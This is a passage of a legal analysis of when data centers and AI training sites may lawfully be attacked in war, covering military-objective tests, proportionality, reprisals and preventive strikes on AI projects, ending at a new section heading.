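Russia said the data centers it hit in Kyiv were working for the Ukrainian armed forces. Ukraine said it was retaliating in kind, and Iran has cited both military work and retaliation as reasons for attacking Amazon. The claim about military work matters most legally, because an attacker may target only fighters and military objectives, with at best a narrow exception for retaliation.

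Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object must meet two conditions at the time of the attack to count as a military objective. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026), a primer by the law professor Michael Schmitt, explains that the object must make an "effective contribution to military action," and that destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a "definite military advantage." Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty and Iran, Israel and the United States are not, but the definition applies to all five because states accept it as customary law, which also binds countries that never joined the treaty.

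### The two conditions

An object can contribute to military action by its nature, location, use or purpose. A military aircraft is military by nature, even when parked, but an ordinary data center is not. A bridge can qualify by location if destroying it would cut off enemy supplies. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by the West Point law professors Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, notes that a data center might qualify by location if it stands on a military base. A company that accepts the US Army's offer of land for a commercial data center may therefore lose some legal protection.

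Most arguments about data centers concern their use, meaning what they are doing now, and their purpose, meaning what the enemy intends to do with them later. The threshold for an effective contribution is low. Just Security's analysis of the Gulf strikes says that storing and processing military intelligence, supporting operational planning and powering military AI all clearly meet it. But the building itself must be serving the armed forces or be certain to do so, so Amazon's cloud contract with the Pentagon does not make every Amazon data center a target.

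The military advantage must be concrete, though it need not be immediate. Economic, political or psychological gains don't count. The attacker has to judge this in the circumstances at the time, so a data center can become a military objective when an army moves in and a civilian object again when the army leaves, unless there is good reason to expect the army to return.

Cloud companies copy data between buildings, and legal analysts disagree about how backups affect the military advantage of attacking one of them. Suppose an army keeps the same intelligence files in three data centers. According to Just Security, destroying one still offers a definite but small advantage. Alcala and Nasu think the advantage may be too small to make the server holding the files a military objective. UNIDIR holds that an attacker must assess the advantage without regard to backups. If Alcala and Nasu are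 right, dispersal can protect civilians as well as data, because an attacker can't lawfully destroy a copy that the army can easily do without. On UNIDIR's reading, each extra copy may make another building a lawful target.

### One military tenant, one target

The law has no category between civilian objects and military objectives, so calling a building "dual-use" because it serves both civilian and military users has no legal effect. Under the majority view, once any part of a building meets both conditions, the whole building is a military objective, however many civilians rely on the rest. The people inside keep their protection, and the attacker must still weigh the expected harm to them.

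The rule applies to each physical structure separately. Schmitt gives the example of a fuel depot where only some tanks hold military fuel. An attacker may target those tanks but not the others, even if the whole depot has one name and one fence. On a campus with six data centers in separate buildings, a military tenant in one building would make only that building a target.

Separate buildings protect civilians much better than separate servers do. Google's software isolation and Microsoft's dedicated servers can keep spies out of the Pentagon's files, but under either arrangement, a building full of other customers' servers could still become a military objective in a war. If the provider moved the military servers into a building next door, the other customers' building would stay civilian.

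Schmitt takes the minority view that if an attacker can identify and strike only the part of a building in military use, the rest remains civilian. This would rarely help a data center's customers against missiles, because the servers stand close together and fire spreads. It might help them against a cyberattack, since a hacker may be able to disable one tenant's servers and leave the others running.

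A power plant that supplies a military command center contributes to military action even if nearly all its electricity goes to homes. By the same reasoning, a plant that supplies a data center running military AI could become a target along with the data center. Nuclear plants have extra protection under Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, which forbids attacks on them, even when they are military objectives, if the attack may release radioactive material and cause severe civilian losses. The exceptions are very narrow. States outside the treaty have a weaker duty to take "particular care." An AI campus beside a nuclear plant does not gain this protection, although an attacker would have to consider the risk of a stray missile hitting the plant.

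### When the attacker isn't sure

An attacker often can't tell what a data center is running. Under the prevailing view, the attacker must then presume the building is civilian. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* likewise tells commanders to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates it is a military objective.

No rule sets exactly how certain an attacker must be that it has the right building. According to Just Security, the required certainty depends on the value of the intended result, the chance of achieving it, the degree of uncertainty and the civilian harm if the attacker is wrong. These factors conflict when a strategic AI project is in a city. A government that believes a rival is close to dominating the world will think it can act on weaker evidence, but the number of people a mistake would harm is a reason to demand stronger evidence.

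The presence of civilians can therefore give a data center some legal protection before anyone weighs their lives against the military gain. This protection lasts only while the attacker doubts whether the data center is a military target. A government that hides military work in a commercial cloud also benefits from the presumption of civilian status, at least against an enemy that obeys it.

An attacker has to determine whether a data center is a lawful target before striking it. If Iran attacked Amazon's data centers to find out what they were being used for, as its state television suggested, it struck them before doing so.

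### Four data centers

The test gives different answers for sites that might look identical from the air. The table assumes a war is under way.

| What the site does | Effective contribution? | Definite advantage? | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs an army's targeting software | Yes, by use | Yes, though backups may reduce it | Military objective |
| Stores soldiers' payroll data | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably civilian |
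| Trained a military model last year and now serves only civilians | No longer | No | Civilian |
| Trains a frontier model with no military user yet | Only with good evidence of planned military use | Speculative | Probably civilian, but open to argument |

Payroll is a borderline case. Just Security gives the example of personnel records for park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers, which would contribute nothing to military action. Soldiers' pay is more closely connected to the fighting, but an army can usually keep fighting when wages are late, so the military gain from destroying the records seems slight. If payroll was the only military function of the Bank Sepah data center in Tehran, it is a weak basis for the strike.

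The site that trained a military model last year isn't a lawful target because of that training alone. The army now has the model and can run it elsewhere, so destroying the site's chips wouldn't take the model away. The site could become a target if the army sent the model back for regular updates, because that would put the site back in military use.

The frontier training site matters most for MAIM, and whether it is a lawful target depends on what counts as purpose. Schmitt says the attacker needs evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will put the object to military use. Worst-case assumptions and the mere possibility of conversion aren't enough. Almost any large AI data center could do military work, so a looser rule would make almost all of them targets.

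Alcala and Nasu read purpose more broadly. They think a data center may qualify before any armed force uses it, and that a contract for military use of its equipment can be enough to show what the enemy intends. They also suggest that specialized computers could qualify because of their exceptional processing power. Their example is El Capitan, a supercomputer that supports nuclear weapons simulations at an American government laboratory. But El Capitan already does military work, so the example does little to justify attacking a commercial campus that does not.

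A closer comparison may be Wildberries, the Russian online retailer whose warehouses Ukraine began bombing in July 2026. Some sellers on its site offer drone parts and body armor, which soldiers can buy. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026), by the legal researcher Davit Khachatryan, argues that the purpose test excludes goods a soldier might buy one day. A general-purpose AI model with no military customer is in much the same position. If the armed forces had ordered the model, the training site would look more like a weapons factory, and the attacker could argue that the site was already in military use.

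A site can also become a lawful target because of what happens to other sites. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026), by Casey Biggerstaff, a US Army officer who teaches law at West Point, cites US Navy guidance on airports. Civilian runways may become military objectives if attacks have made the runways at military bases unusable, because the air force is then likely to move to the civilian ones. An army that has lost its own servers might similarly turn to the nearest commercial data center with enough chips. Successful attacks on military data centers could therefore make civilian ones lawful targets, even if their owners had never dealt with the army.

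### Attacking an enemy's economy

Ukraine and Iran both had economic reasons for attacking data centers. Under the majority view, those reasons do not make a building a military objective. The United States takes a broader view, and its *Law of War Manual* includes objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, as well as its ability to fight, as military objectives. The usual example is oil for export, because the revenue may pay for weapons.

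*The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War* (Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, 2025) gives some of the precedents for the American view. Its defenders point to the US Civil War, when the Union destroyed cotton because the Confederacy exported it to pay for weapons. Ecuador's 1989 naval manual also took the American view. British, French and Russian leaders have justified attacks on oil facilities held by the Islamic State because oil sales partly funded the group. New Zealand's military manual also allowed attacks on some economic targets until the 2017 edition dropped the passage.

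Most states and experts reject the American view. They argue that the link between government revenue and fighting is too remote, since almost every productive business in a country at war pays taxes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that the treaty's drafters meant to leave out indirect contributions. If such contributions counted, the limit to military targets would mean very little.

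Biggerstaff defends the American view as narrower than its critics think. He agrees that earning money for the enemy doesn't automatically make something a target. The attacker must be able to trace the money from a particular facility to particular military operations, and each extra step between the two makes the military advantage less certain. He thinks such a link is possible for some Russian oil ports, because Ukraine's security service says oil pays for around 90 percent of Russia's defense budget.

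A commercial data center would usually fail even this version of the test. Iran would have to trace money from Amazon's customers in Bahrain through the company's accounts and the US Treasury to the American forces fighting it. Its threats to destroy American wealth don't establish that link, because they concern Americans' financial losses rather than any effect on what the US armed forces can do.

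The United States has more to lose than other countries from a permissive version of its own rule, because five American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. An enemy could cite the Pentagon's manual as an excuse to attack them.

### The strikes on Amazon

The public evidence supports treating Amazon's Gulf sites as civilian objects, since no one has shown that any armed force was using them. Just Security concludes that the strikes violated the ban on attacking civilian objects if no military was using the data centers or almost certain to use them. It makes no final judgment because the facts aren't public. Buzatu thinks an attacker would have a serious argument for targeting a data center that materially supported military intelligence or AI targeting, but finds no proof that Amazon's sites did.

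Moffet and Travers are less cautious in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), calling the Iranian attacks likely war crimes, though they say there is too little information to judge the strikes on data centers in Tehran. They also argue that the attacks on Amazon might have been unlawful even if American or Israeli forces had been using the servers. A drone can't pick out the military servers in a mixed building, so they think the attack might be indiscriminate.

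That second argument is hard to reconcile with the majority view, under which the whole building would be a military objective. A drone aimed at the building would then have a lawful target, and the question about harm to civilians would be whether it was proportionate. Their case against the strikes is stronger when it relies on the lack of evidence of military use.

Iran also named whole companies as legitimate targets, but a company can't be a military objective. Khachatryan makes this point about Wildberries, whose warehouses are legally connected only by their owner. If one Amazon data center in the Gulf had been running American targeting software, Iran could lawfully have treated that building as a military objective, but it would have needed separate evidence about any other Amazon data center.

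### Russia, Ukraine and retaliation

If data centers in Kyiv were processing intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces, as Russia claims, they were making an effective contribution to military action. Carrying soldiers' internet traffic probably counts too, since the threshold is low. But Russia also had to expect a definite military advantage from each strike, and an army that can switch to another internet provider within hours loses little from a strike on its current one. Outsiders can't check Russia's claims, so they can't tell whether its strikes were lawful attacks on military objectives, unlawful attacks on civilian objects, or some of each.

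Ukraine's main public explanation, that it was retaliating, is weaker. The law recognizes a form of retaliation called a reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. But Article 52(1) of Additional Protocol I, which binds both Ukraine and Russia, expressly forbids reprisals against civilian objects. If the Yandex data centers were civilian, Russia's earlier strikes did not make it lawful to attack them.

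If the Yandex supercomputers were military objectives, Ukraine did not need to justify the attack as retaliation, though a state may attack a lawful target and also call the attack retaliation. Ukraine may have secret intelligence about Yandex, and it has defended other attacks by citing the targets' military use. After drones hit a Moscow refinery in June, its UN representative said the plant made fuel for Russian tanks and combat aircraft. A similar statement about the Yandex supercomputers, with evidence, would strengthen Ukraine's legal case much more than pointing to Kyiv.

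Economic pressure would not help that case either. Euromaidan Press' *Russia and Ukraine justify their strikes the same way* (2026) quotes President Zelensky's announcement in June of a 40-day operation to influence Russia "in order to press for an end to the war." Schmitt says that pressure on an enemy to stop fighting is not a military advantage, although he acknowledges that an international claims commission made this less clear in a ruling on the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. Ukraine has also called its strikes on Wildberries "long-range sanctions." Khachatryan objects that the law of targeting applies to individual buildings, not to companies and industries as sanctions do. The quick series of strikes on Yandex raises the same suspicion that Ukraine chose the company before it chose the buildings.

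States outside the treaty have slightly more room for reprisals. The United States disputes that customary law forbids all reprisals against civilian objects. A state must still first demand that the enemy stop, try other means and give a warning. The reprisal has to be proportionate, and only very senior officials can authorize it. Only the victim of the original violation may act, and only against the state responsible. Schmitt wrote in July that the exchanges between Iran and its enemies had not met these conditions. Iran's attacks on Amazon in Bahrain were also flawed because they punished Bahrain for what the United States and Israel did.

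Putin's order that commercial data centers reserve capacity for the state could affect later strikes. If officials moved a military command system into one of these centers, the building could become a lawful target that day. But the order alone doesn't show that the army will use any particular building, and much of what a government runs is civilian.

### Has the idea of dual use weakened protection?

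Hathaway, Khan and Revkin argue that talk of "dual-use" objects has blurred the clear line the treaty drew between civilian objects and military objectives. Once an attacker applies the label to a hospital, school or power plant, people begin to expect it to be destroyed, even if its military role was small and the evidence poor. They trace the modern practice largely to the United States, starting with its strikes on Iraq's bridges and electricity supply in 1991.

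One example is an American-led strike near Raqqa, Syria, in March 2017. The coalition said it had hit an Islamic State headquarters and weapons store and had harmed no civilians. Human Rights Watch found that the building was a former school housing displaced families, and documented at least forty civilian deaths. The coalition later admitted to forty civilian deaths and called the building a "militant multifunctional center."

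Hathaway and Revkin recommend that states collect better information about how civilians use possible targets, and make clear that objects that are merely war-sustaining may not be attacked. They also want attackers to take more account of what civilians lose when a shared object is destroyed. Khan, a journalist, took no part in the recommendations.

Targeting lawyers start from the same bright-line rule but reach a different conclusion. Alcala and Nasu also call the idea of dual-use objects misleading, but because it suggests that civilian use should protect a military objective from attack. They say states have long regarded oil refineries and other infrastructure as lawful targets, so the practice is less new than critics believe. Schmitt adds that calling something "critical" or "essential" has no bearing on whether it is a military objective. Civilian reliance matters later, when the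 attacker considers proportionality and precautions. However, he thinks some governments have stretched the definition of a military objective or abandoned it.

The targeting lawyers seem right about the treaty, which makes no exception for a building that many civilians need. But the Raqqa strike shows how much depends on the attacker's information. The coalition didn't need a loose reading of the law to bomb a building full of families, because it believed they weren't there. This kind of error is even more likely with data centers, since people living in a school may be visible from the air while a hospital's records on a server are not.

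The broad reading of purpose makes the problem worse because an attacker who may cite a data center's processing power, or a contract for future work, needs less evidence of what is happening inside. For a shared cloud, the stricter standard seems safer, although it would sometimes force a commander to wait until the enemy's software was about to run.

### Preventive strikes and the UN Charter

These rules cover what a state may attack during a war, but a state considering a preventive strike must first ask whether it may use force at all. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits force between states. The Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024), by the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, lists three exceptions: the other state consents, the Security Council authorizes force, or a state defends itself under Article 51 against an armed attack that has begun or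 is imminent. They conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States, so the United States could not claim self-defense. The same reasoning would apply to a Chinese strike on an American project.

A more permissive theory of self-defense also does little to justify a strike. Some lawyers would let a state act at its last chance to stop an attack, even if the attack is not close in time. As Völkerrechtsblog explains, the enemy must already have committed itself irrevocably to attacking, and no peaceful alternative can remain. Training a powerful model doesn't show that a government has decided to attack anyone. The theory applies even less well to the fear that developers will lose control of the model, because then nobody has decided on an attack.

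The nearest precedent is probably the Israeli and American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) argues that those strikes were not lawful self-defense. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic called Israel's attack "almost certainly illegal," according to Middle East Eye, and said most international lawyers consider preventive self-defense untenable. A strike on an AI project would be even harder to justify, because governments know much less about what an unfinished model will do than about what a nuclear bomb does. But legal opinion may not restrain governments much. Just Security notes that the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defense after the attack.

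*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, takes the opposite position. Its members would recognize superintelligence development anywhere as a threat to all of them and accept that self-defense may require acting early. The treaty would permit measures including cyber sabotage and military action to destroy AI hardware, which members would agree not to treat as aggression. This might work between members, who would arguably have consented in advance. But the treaty would not bind non-members, and a country determined to build superintelligence would have good reason not to join.

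Quieter methods face fewer legal obstacles. Corn and Jensen think that secretly corrupting a rival's training data would probably not count as force. It could still be unlawful interference if it was meant to coerce the rival in matters the rival is entitled to decide. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian equipment, a use of force, but no state has officially said so. The attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues describe therefore become harder to justify legally as they escalate from tampering with a model to missile strikes.

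The presence of civilians near an AI project does not affect whether its work amounts to an imminent armed attack. If a state has no right to use force against a rival's project, bombing it breaches the UN Charter whether the site is in a city or an empty desert.

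## How expected civilian harm is weighed against military advantage

Even after a shared data center becomes a lawful target in a war, the expected harm to civilians who live near it or depend on it can make an attack unlawful. The attacker must weigh that harm against the military advantage it expects to gain. Lawyers now generally agree that civilian deaths from an explosion count in this comparison. They disagree about whether many of the losses to the data center's customers count, and so about how much legal protection those customers give the data center.

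### What an attacker must compare

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated." The rule also binds the United States, Israel and Iran as customary law.

The law sets no number of civilian deaths that counts as "excessive." An attack that decides a battle might lawfully cause far more deaths than one that gains almost nothing, where even two might be too many. The comparison uses the harm and advantage the attacker expected, not the actual results. In *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (Articles of War, 2026), Mark Lattimer of the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights explains that American manuals often judge an attack by what a "reasonable military commander" would have done. By that standard, the roughly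 400 deaths at Amiriyah would count against the American planners only if a reasonable commander would have expected them.

The law forbids attackers from giving civilian harm a weight of zero or treating it as a gain, though either is possible in the inequality used earlier.

A proportionate attack can still be unlawful if the attacker could have done less harm. According to Biggio and Kastelic (2026) in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, an attacker must, where feasible, check that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and warn civilians if circumstances allow. It must also pick the target that endangers civilians less when two targets offer a similar advantage. For example, if an army runs the same software on a military base and in a city cloud, and destroying either set of servers would give the attacker about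 the same advantage, the attacker must choose the base.

### Civilian tenants in a military building

On May 15, 2021, Israel destroyed the Al-Jalaa Tower in Gaza, a 12-story building with apartments and the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera. Israel said Hamas was using several floors. It gave an hour's warning and the occupants got out, so the main civilian loss was the building itself. Lawyers argued afterward about whether Israel had to weigh that loss. The same question arises when a building houses both a bank's servers and an army's.

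Israel and the United States hold that when a building has both military and civilian parts, the whole building is a military objective, so an attacker does not have to weigh damage to the civilian parts against the military advantage. Many armed forces take this view or something close to it, according to Schmitt's *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (2021), a post on the Lieber Institute's blog, Articles of War. Denmark's military manual takes it when an attacker can't separate the military part from the rest. Israel and Denmark say they are more careful in practice, but they treat this as policy rather than a legal duty.

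Israel does count harm to civilian belongings inside the building, such as furniture. According to Just Security, a data center's servers are probably part of the military objective, because they are fixed to the building and connected to each other. A bank that rents space for its own machines might argue that they are belongings, like furniture, rather than part of the building.

The ICRC agrees that the whole building is a lawful target, but says an attacker must still weigh the loss of its civilian uses and the damage to its civilian parts against the military advantage. Otherwise, it argues, even a fairly minor military use would make all the damage to the civilian part irrelevant, however important that part was. For example, one rack of targeting software in a data centre could mean that damage to a thousand racks of civilian records was not counted.

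Schmitt's first objection to the ICRC's view is that the text of the rule covers only damage to civilian objects, and a building can't be a military objective and a civilian object at once. His second is that the view could encourage armies to move into large civilian buildings, since the more civilian property an attack would destroy, the harder it would be to justify. Hathaway and Revkin agree with the ICRC and want states to say clearly that lost civilian use counts. Schmitt replies that losing the use of a building isn't "damage" to it, although the building's usefulness can affect how serious the damage is.

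Schmitt's reading of the text is hard to fault, but his worry about incentives is a less persuasive reason to prefer the American view, which creates a similar incentive. Because that view still counts harm to people, an army that wants legal protection for its servers can put them in an apartment block instead of a commercial cloud. Earlier versions of the Pentagon's manual indicated that commanders need not count civilians in or near a military objective, but the Pentagon removed those passages in 2016, a decision Just Security welcomed.

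### Harm far from the explosion

An attack on a data center can hurt people far away. If a hospital loses records stored there, a doctor may give a patient the wrong drug. Both views count such indirect harm, provided the attacker could foresee it and it consists of death, injury or physical damage.

The Pentagon's manual sets a fairly narrow limit on which civilian harms count. Hathaway and Revkin note that it includes a hospital losing power after an attack on the plant that supplies it. It excludes jobs lost when an attacker destroys a tank factory, because the connection is too remote.

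Inconvenience alone doesn't count under either view. Just Security says that Iran would not have had to weigh the trouble people in Dubai had reaching their bank accounts, unless it led to physical harm such as severe hunger. By that standard, most of what Russians lost when Ukraine hit Yandex, such as taxi bookings and email, would probably not count either. Harm to a household in Kyiv that misses a missile warning because its internet is down is much more likely to count, if Russia could foresee the danger.

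The law is unsettled on harm that is worse than inconvenience but short of injury, and lawyers disagree about whether the loss of a working system is ever harm in itself. Still, by May 2025, 88 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a political declaration that their forces would consider the foreseeable indirect effects of attacks in populated areas. A 2021 NATO handbook lists disrupted financial services among the effects planners should keep in mind. These documents can change how an army plans, but they don't make an attack unlawful.

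Critics of counting indirect harm say it is too much to expect of commanders. An officer planning to hit a power plant may not know whether the nearby hospital has generators, or how many patients need urgent care. This is harder to judge for data centers, because outsiders rarely know which services run inside. Hathaway and Revkin answer that armies plan many strikes well in advance, have a duty to look for this information, and can learn from earlier wars. Attackers can now also learn from earlier attacks on data centers, which CEOBS, citing a conservative estimate, puts at 27 by October 17, 2026. A government that has followed the news from Kyiv or the Gulf can't easily say it didn't expect outages.

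An attacker may fail to foresee a particular death. A cloud company that keeps its customers' identities secret reduces the harm an enemy can foresee, and therefore the legal protection those customers provide. Announcing that a region's hospitals depend on one data center would increase that protection against an enemy that obeys the law, but it would also give useful information to an enemy that wanted to hurt civilians.

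### Whether lost files count

Some Amazon customers in Bahrain and some Yandex customers in Russia permanently lost their files. The proportionality rule covers "damage to civilian objects," so those losses count in themselves only if data is an object.

Most of the legal experts who worked on the *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 guide to the law of cyber warfare, concluded that data is not an object, because a 1987 ICRC commentary describes an object as something visible and tangible. A minority worried that this view would let an attacker delete valuable civilian records without breaking the targeting rules. *Military Objectives 2.0* (Mačák, 2015) argues that data is an object because someone can alter or destroy it.

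Few governments have addressed whether data counts as an object. Biggio and Kastelic found only 11 that had. Seven of them, including France, Germany and Costa Rica, treat data as an object; Israel and Denmark do not; and two are undecided. The ICRC calls the question unresolved but warns that excluding essential civilian data, such as medical records and bank accounts, would create "an important protection gap."

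The dispute over whether data is an object affects how much weight an attacker must give to the losses from a missile strike. A cheap disk might hold the only copy of a city's property records. If data is an object, the attacker has to count the loss of the records as well as the disk.

The dispute matters more for cyber operations. Biggio and Kastelic imagine malicious software that disrupts a power grid serving two data centers, one running military simulations and the other storing social security records. In their first version, the software causes fires, so the operation is an attack under any reading and the attacker must weigh the damage to the civilian data center. In the second, the software erases data but causes no physical damage. States that require physical harm would not call this an attack, so in their view the proportionality rule would not apply. The attacker would still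 have a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians.

Israel and Denmark accept that erasing data can be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical things. Even under their view, a hacker who wipes a hospital's drug records may have to weigh the danger to patients against the military advantage. Social security records get less protection, although some people could go hungry if their payments stopped.

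### Copies in other data centers

Legal analysts disagree about whether a backup can stop a data center from being a military objective. For proportionality, the question is how much military advantage an attacker would gain from a strike if the army has another copy.

Just Security argues that the small advantage of destroying one copy of backed-up data can make a data center a lawful target but justifies very little civilian harm. UNIDIR says attackers should disregard backups when applying the test for a military objective, but it does not say whether they should also disregard them when assessing proportionality. The two may therefore not disagree about proportionality.

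If someone extended UNIDIR's approach to proportionality, an attacker could treat each copy as if it were the only one and accept as many civilian deaths for the fourth copy as for the first. Just Security's approach makes more sense here because the rule concerns the advantage the attacker actually anticipates. An attacker with a realistic plan to destroy every copy could fairly argue that each strike is worth more than it would be alone, but an attacker that knows of one copy and guesses at the rest could not.

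If an army has copies of its targeting software but no spare computers to run them on, destroying its servers may still cripple it for weeks. Backups can also reduce civilian harm. Yandex customers with automatic backups kept their data, so a planner who knew about those backups would expect less civilian loss from the same strike.

### One data center under both views

Suppose two countries are at war, and one runs its army's targeting software in a commercial data center at the edge of a city. The army uses 100 of the building's 1,000 server racks, and the rest serve a bank, several hospitals and the city government. The staff are civilian technicians who take no part in the fighting. The attacker plans a night missile strike and expects fire to destroy every rack.

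| Expected harm | US and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| 10 night staff die | Counts | Counts |
| 4 neighbors die and 30 houses are damaged | Counts | Counts |
| 6 patients die because hospitals lose their records | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| 900 civilian racks burn | Doesn't count | Counts |
| The only copy of the city's property records burns | Probably doesn't count | Counts if data is an object |
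| Two million people can't use their bank for three days | Doesn't count | Disputed |

The attacker must weigh 20 expected deaths and 30 damaged houses under either view. Under the ICRC's view, the attacker must also weigh the burned racks and perhaps the lost records. The bank outage might count too, since the ICRC wants attackers to consider lost civilian use, but other lawyers would call three days without a bank an inconvenience.

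If the software directs missiles at the attacker's troops and the army would need two weeks to get it running elsewhere, a commander might well defend the strike successfully under either view. If the army could switch to another site within an hour, 20 deaths would look excessive under both. In this example, how quickly the army can restore the software matters more than which view is applied.

The views diverge more at a remote site. If the building were in a desert, only two staff were expected to die, and the hospitals kept copies of their records elsewhere, an attacker who takes the American view would have little to weigh besides those two deaths. One who takes the ICRC's view would also have to weigh the damage to 900 civilian racks, although most people would give servers much less weight than lives. A government that wants legal protection for its AI work would therefore get more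 of it by putting the building near where people live than by sharing the building with civilian tenants, but this would also put more people in danger.

The attacker must also look for a less harmful method. If hacking could shut down the army's 100 racks for as long as a missile would, the attacker would have to hack them instead. This is true even under the American view, because hacking would spare the staff and the neighbors. A warning is harder to arrange because it would let the staff leave but might also give the army time to copy its software to another site. The attacker could argue that circumstances didn't allow one.

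### Attacks on a shared power grid

An attacker could instead cut off the data center's electricity, which may harm far more people than hitting the building. The best-known recent legal cases about attacks on power systems concern Russia's missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity system between October 2022 and March 2023.

In March 2024, judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders, Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range aviation at the time of the strikes, and Viktor Sokolov, an admiral (Khan, 2024, *Statement by Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan KC*). In June, the court issued warrants over the same campaign for Sergei Shoigu, the former defense minister, and General Valery Gerasimov, according to RFE/RL's *ICC Issues Arrest Warrants For Russia's Ex-Defense Minister Shoigu, Top General Gerasimov*.

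The prosecutor accused Kobylash and Sokolov of two war crimes (attacking civilian objects and causing excessive civilian harm) and a crime against humanity. Opinio Juris' *Justice for Victims of Missile Attacks in Ukraine* (2024) reports that the strikes damaged more than half of Ukraine's energy infrastructure and left people without heat, water and electricity in winter. The World Bank put the damage at $12 billion.

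Including both war crimes meant the judges did not have to decide whether each substation was a military objective. They found reasonable grounds to believe that Russia had attacked civilian objects. For any installations that might have been military objectives, they said the expected civilian harm "would have been clearly excessive," as quoted in PBS's *International court seeks the arrest of 2 Russian officers over attacks*. Showing that the army also used the electricity would therefore not have been a complete defense.

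Both views count the danger to people's health from a winter without heat, so the warrants do not settle the dispute over mixed buildings. The warrants are also not convictions. Russia is not a member of the court and maintains that Ukraine's energy infrastructure is a legitimate military target, according to Arab News' *International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants for Russia’s Shoigu and Gerasimov*. The judges' phrase "clearly excessive" is a higher threshold than the treaty's "excessive," so an attack might break the proportionality rule without being this war crime.

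There isn't much other case law on indirect harm either. In 2013, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that destroying the Old Bridge in Mostar was disproportionate, even though the bridge was a military objective, because its loss cut residents off from food and medicine. In 2017, the appeals judges overturned that finding and held that military necessity justified the attack.

The timing of an attack can be evidence of what the attacker wanted. Adamski, Kyrychenko and colleagues, in *International Humanitarian Law in Focus*, argue that Russia timed its 2025 strikes for the approach of winter rather than to support military offensives. They defend Ukraine's attacks on Russian refineries, which they say did limited harm to civilians. They openly side with Ukraine, and they count cutting Russia's oil revenue as a military gain, which most states would not. But their point about timing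 is useful for judging any attack on a power supply.

The United States has condemned Russia's strikes on Ukraine's grid, but Lattimer notes that in 2026 it made extensive threats to attack Iran's power plants and bridges. Former senior American military lawyers argued that US forces could assess individual parts of such infrastructure as possible targets, but that attacking all of it would be clearly illegal.

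A single strike meant to stop an AI project differs greatly from a months-long campaign against a whole country's electricity. The gas plants that Louisiana approved for Meta's campus will also supply the public, so destroying them might black out homes and hospitals. If the attacker could isolate the campus by hitting a substation that serves nothing else, it would have to do that instead. It might also use a weapon that causes a temporary outage. NATO in Serbia and the United States in Iraq dropped bombs that disabled electrical equipment with fine conductive fibers and left most of it intact. But an AI campus with good backup generators might keep running through a short outage, which would give the attacker a reason to do more lasting damage to the grid and harm the public more.

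An attacker who wants to black out a city can't make the attack lawful just by pointing to an AI campus on the same grid. Lattimer explains that the ICC can treat an operation as an attack on civilians even if it also had a military purpose. Judges may infer an intent to attack civilians from the harm itself. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal said that some apparently disproportionate attacks may suggest that civilians were the real target. Lattimer therefore thinks commanders take a legal risk when they leave a shared object's civilian uses out of their assessment. If they never tried to justify the damage as incidental, a court is more likely to conclude that they intended it.

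### Weighing a threat from superintelligence

If a government at war believes that the enemy's training site is a military objective and that the model being trained there will soon be superintelligent, it might argue that almost any number of civilian deaths is small compared with permanent domination or extinction.

If the government thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the model will lead to the deaths of 100 million of its people, the expected loss is one million lives, and a strike that kills 50,000 would seem justified. It would still seem justified at a 0.1 percent chance, where the expected loss is 100,000. If the imagined disaster is large enough, the government could defend any strike on the basis of a tiny probability.

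The words "concrete and direct" make this reasoning harder to defend. The ICRC, as quoted by Hathaway and colleagues, says the drafters of the rule wanted the advantage to be "substantial and relatively immediate." An attacker should disregard an advantage that is hardly perceptible or would appear only in the long term. On that reading, a government can't make up for weak evidence by predicting a bigger catastrophe.

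The government would have a better case for a strike if the model were almost finished, the enemy's armed forces had ordered it, and spies had learned what it could do. The government could then weigh a more specific gain, such as delaying an enemy cyberweapon by six months. If the developer had saved a copy of the partly trained model elsewhere and had spare chips, or could rescue its chips as Yandex says it did, the strike might delay the weapon by only a few weeks. Delaying one weapon by a few weeks would justify far fewer civilian deaths than preventing permanent domination.

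The Pentagon's manual lets an attacker ignore remote civilian losses because they are so hard to predict. The effects of an unfinished AI model are at least as hard to predict, so a government that ignored those losses but counted the distant military gains from stopping the model would bias the comparison toward attack.

Fear that the enemy will lose control of its model fits the rule worst, though it might be the most sympathetic reason for a strike. Just Security describes military advantage as hindering the enemy's operations or improving one's own. Preventing an accident that would kill people on both sides does not obviously do either. The attacker could say that an uncontrolled AI would also threaten its armed forces, but the strike would then protect them from an accident rather than from the enemy.

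## Human shields and the defender's duty to keep targets away from civilians

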